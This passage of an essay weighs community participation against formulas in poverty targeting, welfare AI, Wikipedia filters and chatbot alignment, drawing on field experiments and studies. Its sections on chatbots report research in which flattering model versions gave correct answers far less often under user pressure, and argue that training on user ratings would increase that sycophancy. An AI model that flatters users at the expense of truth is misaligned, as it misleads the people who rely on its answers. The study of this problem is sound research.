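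Some risks are also invisible in a single conversation. OpenAI's participants could judge whether a persuasive political message was a good answer to one user, but they could not tell from that one answer whether a permissive rule would let someone send tailored propaganda to millions. The company gives this as a reason to involve experts before making larger changes.

The experiments on Claude also support careful drafting, because models learned best from material that explained the reasons for good behaviour, and a list of popular one-line statements contains few reasons. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read, and says it put precision ahead of accessibility. That may help with training, but it makes the document harder for the public to criticise. But the public can supply reasons too. OpenAI's participants explained their rankings, and Meta's annotators explained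 44 percent of their comparisons. Drafters could use these explanations as well as the vote totals.

Experts working alone also overlook things. Anthropic's original constitution discouraged discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility, which ordinary Americans added. The 21 models in Meta's study came from many developers, yet nearly all leaned towards the same values in English.

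Knowing what a rule will do does not give someone the right to decide whose preferences should give way. An engineer may be able to predict how a model will handle requests for graphic fiction under a looser rule, but this does not settle how much offence or risk people should accept in return for creative freedom. OpenAI focused on preferences its participants broadly shared and left disagreements among them for future research. That was a sensible start, but a company most needs a fair procedure when no single default will satisfy everyone.

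## Conditions under which participation beats a formula

Anyone choosing between participation and a formula can compare the likely losses under each from five problems. The method may use the wrong criterion, and so select the wrong people even if it measures accurately. It may use the right criterion but estimate poorly where each person stands. Powerful people may capture the selection process. The process may use up money and time that could have gone to the people selected. People may also refuse to accept the result.

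| Loss | Route that usually reduces it | What can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong yardstick | Participation | Participants may share a prejudice or a false belief |
| Poor estimates | Formula | People nearby may notice a rare event or a faulty record |
| Capture | Neither reliably | Separate panels protect participation; outside checks on the data protect a formula |
| Cost | Formula, if the data already exist | Door-to-door surveys can cost more than meetings |
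| Refusal | Participation | People may distrust whoever takes part |

Participation is the better choice when its gains on the yardstick and in acceptance outweigh its losses elsewhere. In the first Indonesian experiment, it was slightly less accurate than the formula, but it cost less and satisfied residents more. The loss of accuracy was larger in Niger, with no detectable gain in satisfaction.

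*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI and AI safety, gives four reasons for collective input into AI safety. Three correspond to losses in the table: critical information is spread among many people, institutions have incentives that conflict with safety, and people affected by a system should have a voice in it. The fourth is to stop knowledge and influence from concentrating in a few large companies. A designer who accepts all four still has to work out how much participation would cost and how much accuracy it would sacrifice.

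### Three methods in Bangladesh

Aiken and colleagues measured accuracy, cost and acceptance in the same place. The charity GiveDirectly wanted to pay about $300 each to the poorest 21 percent of households in part of Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. Fieldworkers listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages, then surveyed the consumption and assets of 5,006 households in 180 neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods also ranked households at meetings. All four local phone companies supplied records for households that consented.

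The phone-based method is also a formula. It predicts consumption per person from 1,578 statistics, such as how often people make calls, how much credit they add and how widely they travel. The researchers fitted this model and the proxy-means test to three quarters of the surveyed households, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

Each method had to find the poorest 21 percent by consumption. There were as many payments as poor households, so one error rate covers both inclusion and exclusion errors.

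| Method | Error rate | Correlation with consumption | Fixed cost | Cost per household screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-means test | 48% | 0.65 | $52,900 | $1.25 |
| Phone-based model | 68% | 0.23 | $46,600 | about $0 |
| Community meetings | 74% | 0.15 | $19,300 | $2.33 |
| Random choice | 79% | 0.00 | – | – |

The proxy-means test's lead is probably overstated. The test used assets recorded in the same interviews as consumption, in March 2023, and Aiken and colleagues describe it as a best case. The meetings took place in November. If a family's fortunes had changed over the summer, the meeting could have ranked it correctly and still appeared wrong. The meetings also ranked households only within a neighbourhood. When the target was instead the poorest 21 percent of each neighbourhood, the error rates were 57 percent for the test, 72 percent for the phone model and 74 percent for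 the meetings.

Judging the methods by a different measure reversed the result in Indonesia, but not here. The researchers asked households whether they had more or less than others in their village. The correlation with these answers was 0.44 for the test, 0.23 for the phone model and 0.20 for the meetings. Neighbours' private ratings of one another matched consumption better than the meetings did, with a correlation of 0.23. Either the meetings lost some of what neighbours knew, or the participants deliberately considered things other than consumption; they did favour widows and widowers.

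The meetings were more widely accepted than the phone model. In a later survey of 1,100 households, 58 percent were satisfied with how the meetings chose recipients and 79 percent thought the meetings were fair, compared with 32 and 45 percent for the phone model. This is surprising because the meetings gave out only about $9 per recipient. But the researchers had not assigned the methods at random, the meetings' payments were more recent, and almost nobody had explained the phone model to residents. According to the slides by Aiken and colleagues, one respondent thought the meeting had held a lottery. The survey also did not cover a proxy-means test, the meetings' main rival on accuracy.

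### When a cheaper method wins

Suppose a programme has a budget B and must screen N households at a cost of c each. If a share a of the remaining money reaches the right households, the method delivers

a(B − cN)

Let method 1 be cheaper and less accurate than method 2. It delivers more when

a₁(B − c₁N) > a₂(B − c₂N)

Moving the terms in B to one side and dividing by N gives

B/N < (a₂c₂ − a₁c₁) / (a₂ − a₁)

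The choice therefore depends on the budget per household screened. A proxy-means test typically costs $4 per household, the median of published figures. With the Bangladeshi accuracy figures of 0.52 for the test and 0.32 for the phone model, the threshold is

(0.52 × 4 − 0.32 × 0) / (0.52 − 0.32) = $10.40

If a government has $8 million and a million households to screen, the phone model gets $2.56 million to the right households and the test gets $2.08 million to them. With $20 million, the phone model gets $6.4 million to them and the test gets $8.32 million. At Bangladesh's unusually low screening cost of $1.25 per household, the budget above which the test does better falls to $3.25 per household.

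Aiken and colleagues put the two thresholds higher, at $15 and $4. The simple calculation counts money that reaches the wrong household as wasted. They use Hanna and Olken's welfare formula, in which such a payment still does some good, so the phone model's mistakes reduce welfare by less.

GiveDirectly had about $50 per household screened in Bangladesh, well above either threshold. The test would have achieved 58.5 percent of the welfare gain from perfect, costless targeting. The phone model would have achieved 45.1 percent, the meetings 38.8 percent and random choice 32.6 percent. A government would have to value the meetings' other advantages at about 20 percentage points of that gain to prefer them.

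In Togo, a similar programme had only about $24 per household, and the phone model was closer to the test in accuracy. The phone model did slightly better, achieving 68.1 percent of the possible gain against the test's 65.7 percent. The Togo data left out households that researchers could not match to a phone, which helped the phone model. But the total screening cost used for the test fits $1.25 per household, while Aiken and colleagues give the Togolese cost as $4, which would have widened the phone model's lead. Togo had no community rankings to compare.

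Aiken and colleagues looked at the cash-assistance budgets of 95 countries. In 66, the budget was large enough to favour the proxy-means test whether they used figures from Bangladesh or Togo. In 10, it was small enough to favour phone data either way. In the other 19, the better method depended on which country's figures they used. Phone-based targeting would be best in 10 to 30 percent of the countries. The upper figure applies only if all 19 resemble Togo.

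A single programme can have much less to spend per household than a country's whole budget would allow. Bangladesh's government cash programmes typically have $10 million to $300 million and must screen all 41 million households, which leaves between 24 cents and about $7 per household. Phone data might suit such a programme better than a survey, unless it could share the cost of the survey with other programmes.

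The meetings cost more and were less accurate than the phone model, so by this standard they would not be the best choice for a large programme at any budget. They would have needed to be far more accurate. In a simulation that raised their correlation with consumption from 0.15 to 0.50, they became the best choice for budgets of $10 to $30 per household, assuming the test cost $4.

These calculations leave out residents' time, which would add about 9 percent to the cost of the test and 94 percent to the cost of a meeting for households that attend. They also assume a single round of payments. Governments often use a list for several years, which spreads the cost of a survey, but a proxy-means test loses about nine percentage points of accuracy for each year its data age. Phone models also need upkeep, since a model trained in one country does not work in another.

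### The argument from villages to AI

A trained AI system can judge another case for almost nothing, so cost will rarely favour participation. (Building the system can be expensive. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a consultancy, according to the Pulitzer Center.) Participation in AI therefore has to be justified mostly by a better measure, less capture or greater acceptance.

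The village experiments support that case only if AI systems resemble villages in four ways. There must be an identifiable community to ask. Its members must be able to observe what matters. Researchers need a measure of success that is independent of both participation and the formula, so that they can tell which does better. And the system must not optimise so hard that small errors in people's judgements become large ones. These conditions hold to quite different degrees for a model that allocates benefits or checks applications, a filter that flags vandalism on Wikipedia, and a chatbot with users all over the world.

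### Whether there is a community to ask

A welfare office knows who has applied for benefits, but it still has to decide whether to consult them or the wider public, which pays for the benefits. The two groups disagree. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human caseworker with a longer wait and a faster AI system with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongly rejecting an application. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other participants to choose the AI, and the others overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Only about 20 percent of the American sample received benefits, so a vote there would mainly have recorded the views of people whose claims the system would not assess.

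Wikipedia is closer to a village, because its regular editors share written rules and are used to settling disputes on discussion pages. A project page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers plan their work, proposes letting each community switch on an automatic anti-vandalism tool and choose its settings. The best objection is that the tool also affects newcomers, who may lose harmless edits to a filter that only experienced editors helped to define. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a field study in which all 12 participants had made roughly 900 edits or more. The project page also calls for a clear way for editors to report mistakes and have their edits restored. That protects newcomers from individual errors but gives them no say over what counts as damage.

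A global chatbot has no such community. Sharvari Bondre, in an article for a Munich institute on AI ethics, argues that affected communities can hardly shape a model designed for every purpose, and that its developers have little incentive to share control. In *Participation in the age of foundation models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) respond to this problem by proposing a layer between the general model and its final uses, with resources for one field such as datasets, audits and adapted models. A union, a local government or a non-profit could own that layer. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a community could decide, without worldwide agreement, how video-game characters represent it.

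Participation works best when the effects stay within the community. A nurses' union could set the rules for an assistant that its members use, although patients would deserve a say too. But if a chatbot helps someone write tailored propaganda, its readers may not belong to any group that was consulted. A model that a community adapts can also inherit biases from the general model it is based on, as Bondre points out, and many communities lack the money or skill to adapt one.

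### Whether people can observe what matters

Wikipedia's editors can see almost everything they need to judge an edit. They can compare it with the previous version and look up the page's history. In the *Wikibench* study, editors labelled 757 edits as damaging or not and recorded how confident they were, and they could discuss the edits with each other. When several people labelled the same edit, they usually agreed and were confident. Some disagreements were real differences in judgement. For example, one edit had split a link in two, which some editors thought broke the style rules and others thought made the text easier to read.

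People who deal with a benefits system see part of what matters. Recipients know how an investigation affects a household, but not whether a model treats whole groups unequally. Staff can notice what a score leaves out. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) discusses a model that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to screen child-welfare reports. Used alone, the model would have produced a 20 percent gap between Black and white children in the rate of cases chosen for investigation. Workers who considered each family's wider circumstances reduced the gap to 9 percent, although a smaller gap does not prove that each decision was right.

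Chatbot users can tell whether a reply is pleasant and clear, but often not whether it is true. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one language model. One was instructed to put accuracy first, two were instructed to flatter the user to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6 percent, and the most flattering version 8.7 percent. The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy with one of the versions and another 198 use one for feedback on emails. People rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

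These users were not necessarily making a mistake, since the accuracy figures come from a separate test and the accurate version did not lead to detectably better emails. But their ratings did not reflect that one version kept correct answers far more often than another. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

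*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people prefer and trust flattering replies that can worsen their judgement. The best counter-evidence is an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), where an ordinary model measurably flattered people, yet talking to it made their decisions more accurate on average when there was a correct answer. The study also found little evidence that users' choices push developers towards more harmful flattery. So users may be right that a chatbot helps them overall, while their ratings remain a poor guide to which version helps most.

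### Whether an independent yardstick exists

Researchers can sometimes collect independent data to test an allocation model, as they did with consumption surveys in the villages. For Smart Check, Amsterdam had only its own staff's past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher whom the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn that this group commits more fraud. Testing the model on the same records could then make the error look correct.

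Even a sound measurement may be too narrow. Allegheny County evaluated its model's accuracy and racial disparities. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* argues that such an evaluation cannot determine whether treating poverty as a sign of risk is itself harmful. The reply is that no test could settle that question, and that measuring errors is still worthwhile. Both points are right, so the county needs measurements to judge the model's estimates and some other process to judge the model's aim.

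Which of two Wikipedia filters looked better depended on the test data. The older filter, ORES, learned from editors' labels, and the newer one, Revert-Risk, learned from which edits people had undone. Revert-Risk's developers tested both on undone edits, and Revert-Risk did better in almost all cases. Kuo and colleagues tested both on labels that editors had agreed on. Given one damaging edit and one harmless edit, ORES gave the damaging one a higher score 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for Revert-Risk. People undo edits for many reasons. In one case, Revert-Risk correctly predicted that someone would undo an edit, but the edit had removed vandalism and the vandal was the one who undid it.

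These labels may not be a fully independent test, since they came from the community itself and ORES had the advantage of learning from similar ones. However, five other editors relabelled 33 edits on which the new labels differed from older ones made by people working alone, and they tended to agree with the new labels. For a question like vandalism, where the community sets the standard, agreement among editors who have not seen one another's answers may be the most independent test available.

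Nobody has a measure for everything a global chatbot does, but some narrow uses have one. Two studies measured how people were doing rather than how much they liked the product. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several institutions that compared students who used an AI mental-health tool with students who did not. After up to six weeks, the tool seemed to help its users maintain positive feelings. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the chatbot service Character.AI twice and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. This study was not an experiment, so other changes in people's lives may explain part of the link.

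Nobody can measure the right answer to whether a chatbot should discuss abortion neutrally or how much offence its fiction should be allowed to cause. This weakens the argument from villages, but it does not favour a formula, because nobody can show that a formula estimates the right answer better either. The strongest evidence for formulas therefore does not apply to these questions.

### Whether optimisation is limited

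A benefits model chooses among applications that already exist. Paying one household in five is also much less selective than keeping the best of a thousand answers, so rare large errors are less likely to dominate the results. People can still change what they report, as officials did when they falsified Colombia's poverty scores.

A Wikipedia filter also assesses what people have already written, and an editor can undo its mistakes. Communities can make it act on fewer edits by choosing a high cut-off. An analysis on Wikimedia Phabricator estimates an error rate of about 10 percent at a cut-off of 0.65 and about 1 percent at 0.87. Vandals may learn to avoid the filter, but editors can still find and remove their changes by hand.

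Chatbots are the hardest case, because training changes the answers until they score well. If a developer trained a model on choices like those in the experiment with 500 people, the model would become more flattering, and adding more voters would not help. Stopping the training early or collecting fresh ratings would not catch the flattery either, because those methods catch faults that people dislike, and people liked being flattered.

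Developers could instead ask people what they want before showing them any replies. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Some may have said this only because it sounded respectable. But flattery is less likely to determine the result when people state a general aim than when they choose between a reply that praises them and one that corrects them.

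## Ways of combining local judgement with a formula

One way to divide the work is for people to state an aim and a model to pursue it, so that people set the values and the formula does the measuring. The hybrid in the first Indonesian experiment nearly reversed these roles, with neighbours doing most of the estimating and a formula making the final choice by the government's measure.

### Residents propose and a formula decides

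In 217 subvillages, residents ranked every household with the same cards and string as in the community meetings. The facilitator told them at the start that government enumerators would check the households ranked poorest. The enumerators then visited 1.5 times as many households as there were payments, and the formula chose the recipients from those. With 16 payments for 54 households, the enumerators would visit 24, and 8 of those would get no payment. The other 30 could not be paid, however low they would have scored.

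The idea was reasonable because a leader's cousin on the shortlist would still have to pass the test, so residents had less reason to put him there, and because enumerators would have fewer homes to visit. But Alatas and colleagues report disappointing results.

| | Formula | Community meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households misclassified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Match with consumption | 0.451 | 0.386 | 0.384 |
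| Match with neighbours' private rankings | 0.506 | 0.752 | 0.649 |
| Residents' satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | 3.04 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Households a resident would add to the list | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.54 |
| Subvillage heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Complaints in the box | 1.69 | 0.61 | 1.14 |
| Administrative cost per village | $146 | $65 | $166 |

The check did not reduce errors, probably because a poor household had to be selected by both the meeting and the formula, and each made mistakes. The formula could not restore a household that the meeting had left off the shortlist, and it could reject one that the meeting had ranked correctly. In the example of the three invented households from the first section, if the government has two payments, it checks all three households. Neighbours put C, whose main earner has fallen ill, at the poor end, but C has the highest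 score, so the money goes to A and B and the neighbours' most useful correction is undone.

The formula also reduced the influence of the residents' own idea of poverty. Among households with the same consumption, the community meetings ranked widows 11 percentiles poorer than others. The hybrid's final lists ranked them only about 3 percentiles poorer, which is indistinguishable from zero. The tendency to rank larger households as richer also fell by half.

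Under the hybrid, households wanted to add as many names to the list as they did under the formula alone, which fits the earlier suggestion that residents care whether their own community makes the final decision. Subvillage heads, however, preferred the hybrid to the formula.

The hybrid cost $166, including $65 for the meeting, so its survey of 24 homes must have cost around $100. The full survey of 54 homes cost $146. If the cost were proportional to the number of visits, the shorter survey would have cost only about $65. Much of the expense apparently comes from sending enumerators to a village at all. Counting residents' time, the hybrid cost $213, against $153 for the formula.

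Alatas and colleagues conclude that there is no case for this hybrid, and suggest that this may be because its main purpose was to prevent elite capture, of which there was little. The hybrid might be worth its cost where leaders do favour their families. The length of the shortlist also matters, and the experiment tried only one length. A shortlist of 16 would leave the choice entirely to the meeting, and one of 54 entirely to the formula. A government can check whether a shortlist is too short by surveying a few randomly chosen households outside it to see how many are poor.

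Indonesia's usual procedure in 2011 also relied on a shortlist. Enumerators took names from the 2008 poverty census, asked village leaders to suggest others, and tested only those households. In a report on the later experiment, which involved payments of almost $1,000, Alatas and colleagues estimated the effect of testing every household instead. Across 200 villages, the programme would have reached about 2,400 eligible households out of some 14,600, rather than 1,400. It would also have paid about 2,200 more ineligible households, and the survey would have cost almost three times as much.

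Households can also nominate themselves. In another 200 villages, anyone could go to a registration site and answer the formula's questions, and 48,794 households, about 19 percent of the population, did so. Surveyors then visited most of the applicants who seemed to qualify. About half of those visited failed this second test, so many applicants had probably understated what they owned. The final recipients consumed about 12 percent less than those chosen by the usual procedure, although the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. Better-off households had been less likely to apply, including some that would have wrongly qualified under the formula.

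This method cost the government about half as much as testing everyone would have. But applicants spent time and travel money worth about $108,000 in total, compared with about $9,000 for households under the usual procedure. Making people travel further, or requiring both spouses to attend, did not screen out better-off households more effectively. The programme still missed 85 percent of eligible households, so a government using this method would need to find out how many of them had never applied, and why.

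### A formula proposes and residents edit

After the first experiment, Alatas and colleagues suggested reversing the order, so that a formula would draw up the list and residents could then add very poor households it had missed. The later experiment came close to this, since residents started from a list, drawn from the 2008 census, that filled about 75 percent of the places. In 100 villages, residents could replace names on the list as well as add them. In another 100, they could only add names, and the listed households kept their places if they still met the programme's rules.

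Protecting the government's names from replacement did not make the final list more accurate. Recipients consumed about 3 percent less where residents could replace names than where they could only add them, a difference well within the margin of error. Sumarto and colleagues also found a weaker link between poverty and selection where residents could only add names, and attribute this to the tighter limits on residents' choices.

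The edited lists were less accurate than those from the usual formula procedure, and the odds of wrongly including a household were about twice as high. Part of that gap arose because the edited lists were longer. The meetings listed 7.7 percent of surveyed households, compared with 4.3 percent for the formula, and a longer list leaves more room for inclusion errors even if residents choose just as carefully.

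People approved of the edited lists more than the formula's lists. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of fairness rose from 0.49 to 0.55, and willingness to use the process again rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Familiarity with the method may explain some of this gain. Only about 30 percent of people in the formula villages had any opinion on whether the method was accurate, compared with about half where residents held meetings. Residents made the final decision in this hybrid but not in the first, which may be why this one won more approval. But the two experiments also differed in their payments and locations, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

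Editing the list was cheap because the government already had a census. The meetings cost about $60 per village to run and took about $330 worth of residents' time, while the formula survey cost the government about $600. A government without a list would have to pay for one first.

Alatas and colleagues found that capture was not a problem in these villages, but residents may accept the names on a government's list too readily, as villagers in Niger seem to have done. A government can test for this by having residents in some villages rank households before they see the list. If those villages end up with very different recipients, residents elsewhere were probably deferring to the list.

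Staff who review a model's recommendations have much the same role as these residents. Their corrections vary in value, as the earlier examples of Allegheny County's child-welfare workers and the American doctors show. An organisation can check whether its reviewers help by recording every override and comparing the outcomes with those of similar cases where staff accepted the recommendation.

### People set the weights and a formula applies them

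Neither Indonesian hybrid changed what the formula was meant to measure. People can change that by saying which of two cases should come first, and a program then finds the weights that best fit their answers.

Suppose 100 residents compare pairs of invented households that differ in only one respect. When one household consumes 100,000 rupiah less per person each month, 73 residents would pay it first. When a widow heads one household, 86 would pay hers first. When the main earner in one household is ill, 62 would pay that one first. The usual reward model, described in the first section, converts these shares into differences in score:

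ln(73/27) ≈ 1.0, ln(86/14) ≈ 1.8, ln(62/38) ≈ 0.5

The fitted formula is therefore

priority = −(consumption / 100,000) + 1.8 × (widow) + 0.5 × (earner ill)

It can now rank households A, B and C. B is the widow's household, and C is the one whose main earner is ill.

| Household | Priority, using the proxy-means test's estimate of consumption | Priority, using actual consumption |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −2.6 |
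| B | −3.7 + 1.8 = −1.9 | −4.1 + 1.8 = −2.3 |
| C | −5.7 + 0.5 = −5.2 | −2.5 + 0.5 = −2.0 |

The residents' weights move B ahead of A, although B consumes more. But better weights correct only the program's goal, not its factual errors, and the proxy-means test it relies on puts C's consumption at more than twice its true level. If there were two payments, they would go to B and A. With accurate consumption figures, they would go to C and B.

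A further comparison can test the weights. If a widow's household consumes 100,000 rupiah more than another household, the weights give her a lead of 0.8 (1.8 − 1.0), so 69 of the 100 residents should choose her. If only 50 do, residents aren't simply adding up the considerations, and the formula needs another term.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) used this approach with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops with surplus food call the organisation, which chooses a recipient such as a food pantry and finds a volunteer to make the delivery. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations, and 20 percent of recipient organisations were getting 70 percent of the food. Giving more to needier places can mean longer drives for volunteers, and data cannot settle how much extra driving is worthwhile.

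Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation. A program fitted a separate set of weights to each person's choices. Participants could also assign points to the features by hand, look at example decisions from the fitted and hand-made models, and keep the model that represented them better. Giving each person a separate model preserves disagreements that would be lost if developers pooled everyone's choices.

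When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a voting method called the Borda rule. If there are m options, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and none to its last. Suppose three models rank the options X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, Z, X. The totals are

X = 3 × 2 = 6, Y = 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, Z = 2 × 1 = 2

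Y wins, although three of the five models rank X above Y. That may be a good compromise, since the other two rank X last. But without Z on the list, X would beat Y by three points to two. Whoever decides which organisations are eligible can therefore alter the result without changing anyone's weights. A simple check is to remove the least likely recipients and see whether the top recommendation stays the same.

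In tests on past donations, the combined algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. Participants trusted it and considered it fair. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the organisation's managers made decisions. The dispatchers would still make the final choice. The system shows them each option's score and its average rank within each group, so they can see when volunteers and recipients disagree.

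However, the group was small. Twenty-three people started, 15 completed all the individual sessions, and nearly all were white. The people who eat the food took no part, and staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. Lee and colleagues chose the features, picking those that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data, so participants could not give weight to a consideration without data, however much they cared about it. The researchers add that the way participants built their models may have influenced the views they expressed. Asking the same people again, with new pairs and a different method, would show how stable their weights are.

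Freedman and colleagues gave weights based on the public's judgements a narrower role in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first published in 2018. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm selects a plan that allows the most transplants, and several plans may tie. The researchers asked members of the public to choose between invented patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems, and used the answers to estimate a score for each type of patient. The algorithm used these scores only to choose between tied plans, so public opinion could not reduce the number of transplants. In simulations, the scores still changed which kinds of patient were more likely to get a kidney.

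Using the public's weights only to break ties limits the damage they can do but doesn't show that the weights are fair. The participants were not patients waiting for a kidney, and some may have marked down heavy drinkers out of dislike rather than on principle. Before using the weights, a hospital could ask people for their reasons and then run the exchange with and without each weight to see who gains and who loses.

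Designers can also infer weights from decisions an organisation has already made. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this for Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families on conditions such as sending their children to school. They estimated how much different households gained from the programme, then looked for the welfare weights that would justify its priorities. If a programme gives two households equal priority, but a payment does twice as much for the first as for the second, its priorities imply that each unit of benefit to the first household counts half as much. Progresa gave priority to indigenous households, but the implied weight on their welfare was lower than for other households once the researchers accounted for their larger gains.

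An official could use this method to find out what a programme has been favouring and decide whether to defend it. Copying the inferred weights into a new formula would be risky, because past decisions may reflect prejudice, political pressure or poor information. If a study overestimates what one group gains, the method will also understate how much the programme values that group, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with other plausible estimates of the gains.

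### Paying neighbours for truthful reports

A programme may want people's knowledge of the facts rather than their values, but people who stand to gain from the answer may not report the facts honestly. Hussam, Rigol and Roth examined this problem in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2022). They asked owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India, to rank nearby owners by how much each would profit from a grant, then gave about $100 to a randomly chosen third of the owners. Because the grants were random, they could compare highly ranked owners who received one with highly ranked owners who did not.

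The average return was 9.4 percent of the grant per month, compared with an estimated 24 to 30 percent for owners whom their peers ranked in the top third. This is much better evidence of local knowledge than the Javanese rankings of food spending. One likely reason is that owners can see a neighbour's customers and stock more easily than what a family eats.

People gave less reliable rankings when they knew the rankings would influence who received a grant. Paying them for truthful answers helped correct this. Such payments are hard to design because nobody yet knows the right answer, so the researchers used a rule that compared each person's answer with what others said.

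Suppose the question is whether Meena's business is one of the best. One neighbour predicts that another neighbour has a 40 percent chance of saying yes. Sunita's answer then adjusts this forecast. A yes raises it to 80 percent, and a no lowers it to zero. Sunita's payment depends on how well the adjusted forecast, q, predicts the answer of a third neighbour:

payment = 2q − q² if the third neighbour says yes, and 1 − q² if the third neighbour says no

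If Sunita believes the third neighbour will say yes with probability p, saying yes earns her 0.36 + 0.6p on average and saying no earns her 1 − p. Saying yes earns more whenever p is above 0.4, the original forecast. If Sunita has seen that Meena's business is doing well, she has reason to think others will have noticed too, so she earns most by telling the truth.

The rule rewards people for reporting what their neighbours also believe, which is not always true. If most people wrongly believe that women run businesses badly, an honest person who knows better will earn less. Neighbours can also agree on their answers in advance. Paying people cannot give them knowledge they lack, as the Javanese experiment showed. The best check is the one Hussam and colleagues used, which is to give some grants at random, measure the results, and see whose rankings were right.

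### A community defines a category and a model finds cases

A model can apply a community's standard to far more cases than its members could read, but only if the community has a standard. Editors of the Dutch Wikipedia wanted a model that would rate the quality of articles, as one already did on the English Wikipedia. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when developers asked how the Dutch community graded its articles, it had labels for the best and the worst but had failed since 2004 to agree on anything in between. The editors were reluctant to adopt the English scale.

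The developers started with a five-grade scale that they knew was crude. For example, the middle grade meant only that an article was a certain length. They posted the first model's ratings of 100 articles and invited editors to criticise them. One editor wrote that an article met the rule for the middle grade but deserved a lower one, because it was mostly a summary and had only one source. Such comments led the editors to rewrite the scale.

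Three editors then graded each of another 100 articles and disagreed about 56 of them. Much of the disagreement came from a rule that every article above the lowest grade needed a source, which some editors applied very strictly. After discussing the cases, they decided to require a source only from the middle grade upwards and to accept more kinds of source. The model had helped the community work out its own standard, which years of general discussion had not done.

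The final version learned from 160 articles and gave the agreed grade 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Even if all 160 articles served as test cases, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. The figure measures agreement with grades that the group settled by discussion, and individual editors had often disagreed before that.

Editors who chose to use the model could see its ratings as they worked. A Dutch editor set up a page where they could report odd ratings, and led a weekly discussion of them. Editors might conclude that the model had misapplied the guideline, that the guideline itself was wrong, or that both were right and the person who complained had misunderstood. The discussions therefore separated mistakes in applying a standard from faults in the standard, which an error rate cannot do.

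Halfaker and colleagues argue that people are more likely to adopt models and guidelines that they helped to write. That is plausible, but one project without a comparison group cannot establish it. The editors who took part were also volunteers with an interest in the project, so they may not have shared the views of newcomers or readers. The community could check this by asking editors who had no part in the project to grade a random sample of articles without seeing the model's ratings.

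In Chicago, volunteers used a similar method to challenge an official set of categories. The police department had long published its own summaries of complaints against officers but not the complaints themselves. In 2020, a judge ordered it to release the text. The Invisible Institute, a local non-profit, organised hundreds of volunteers to read complaints and sort them by subject. Developers then trained a model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the rest.

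*The Data are Clear*, an article by the head of HRDAG, a human rights research group that worked on the project, reports that the police summaries often played down what people had alleged. Some complaints that volunteers classed as sexual assault appeared in the summaries as something more routine, such as an improper search. Volunteers also noticed that many people complained that the police had not responded to reports of missing persons. Two researchers followed this up in an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

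A model trained on the department's categories could have scored well on a test while repeating the same understatements. The volunteers improved the result by changing what the model looked for. HRDAG concludes more broadly that public participation makes AI research more reliable and precise, but the article gives no error rate for the Chicago model. New readers could estimate one by sorting a random sample of complaints without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include complaints that the model placed in no serious category, since those would include any allegation of assault it missed.
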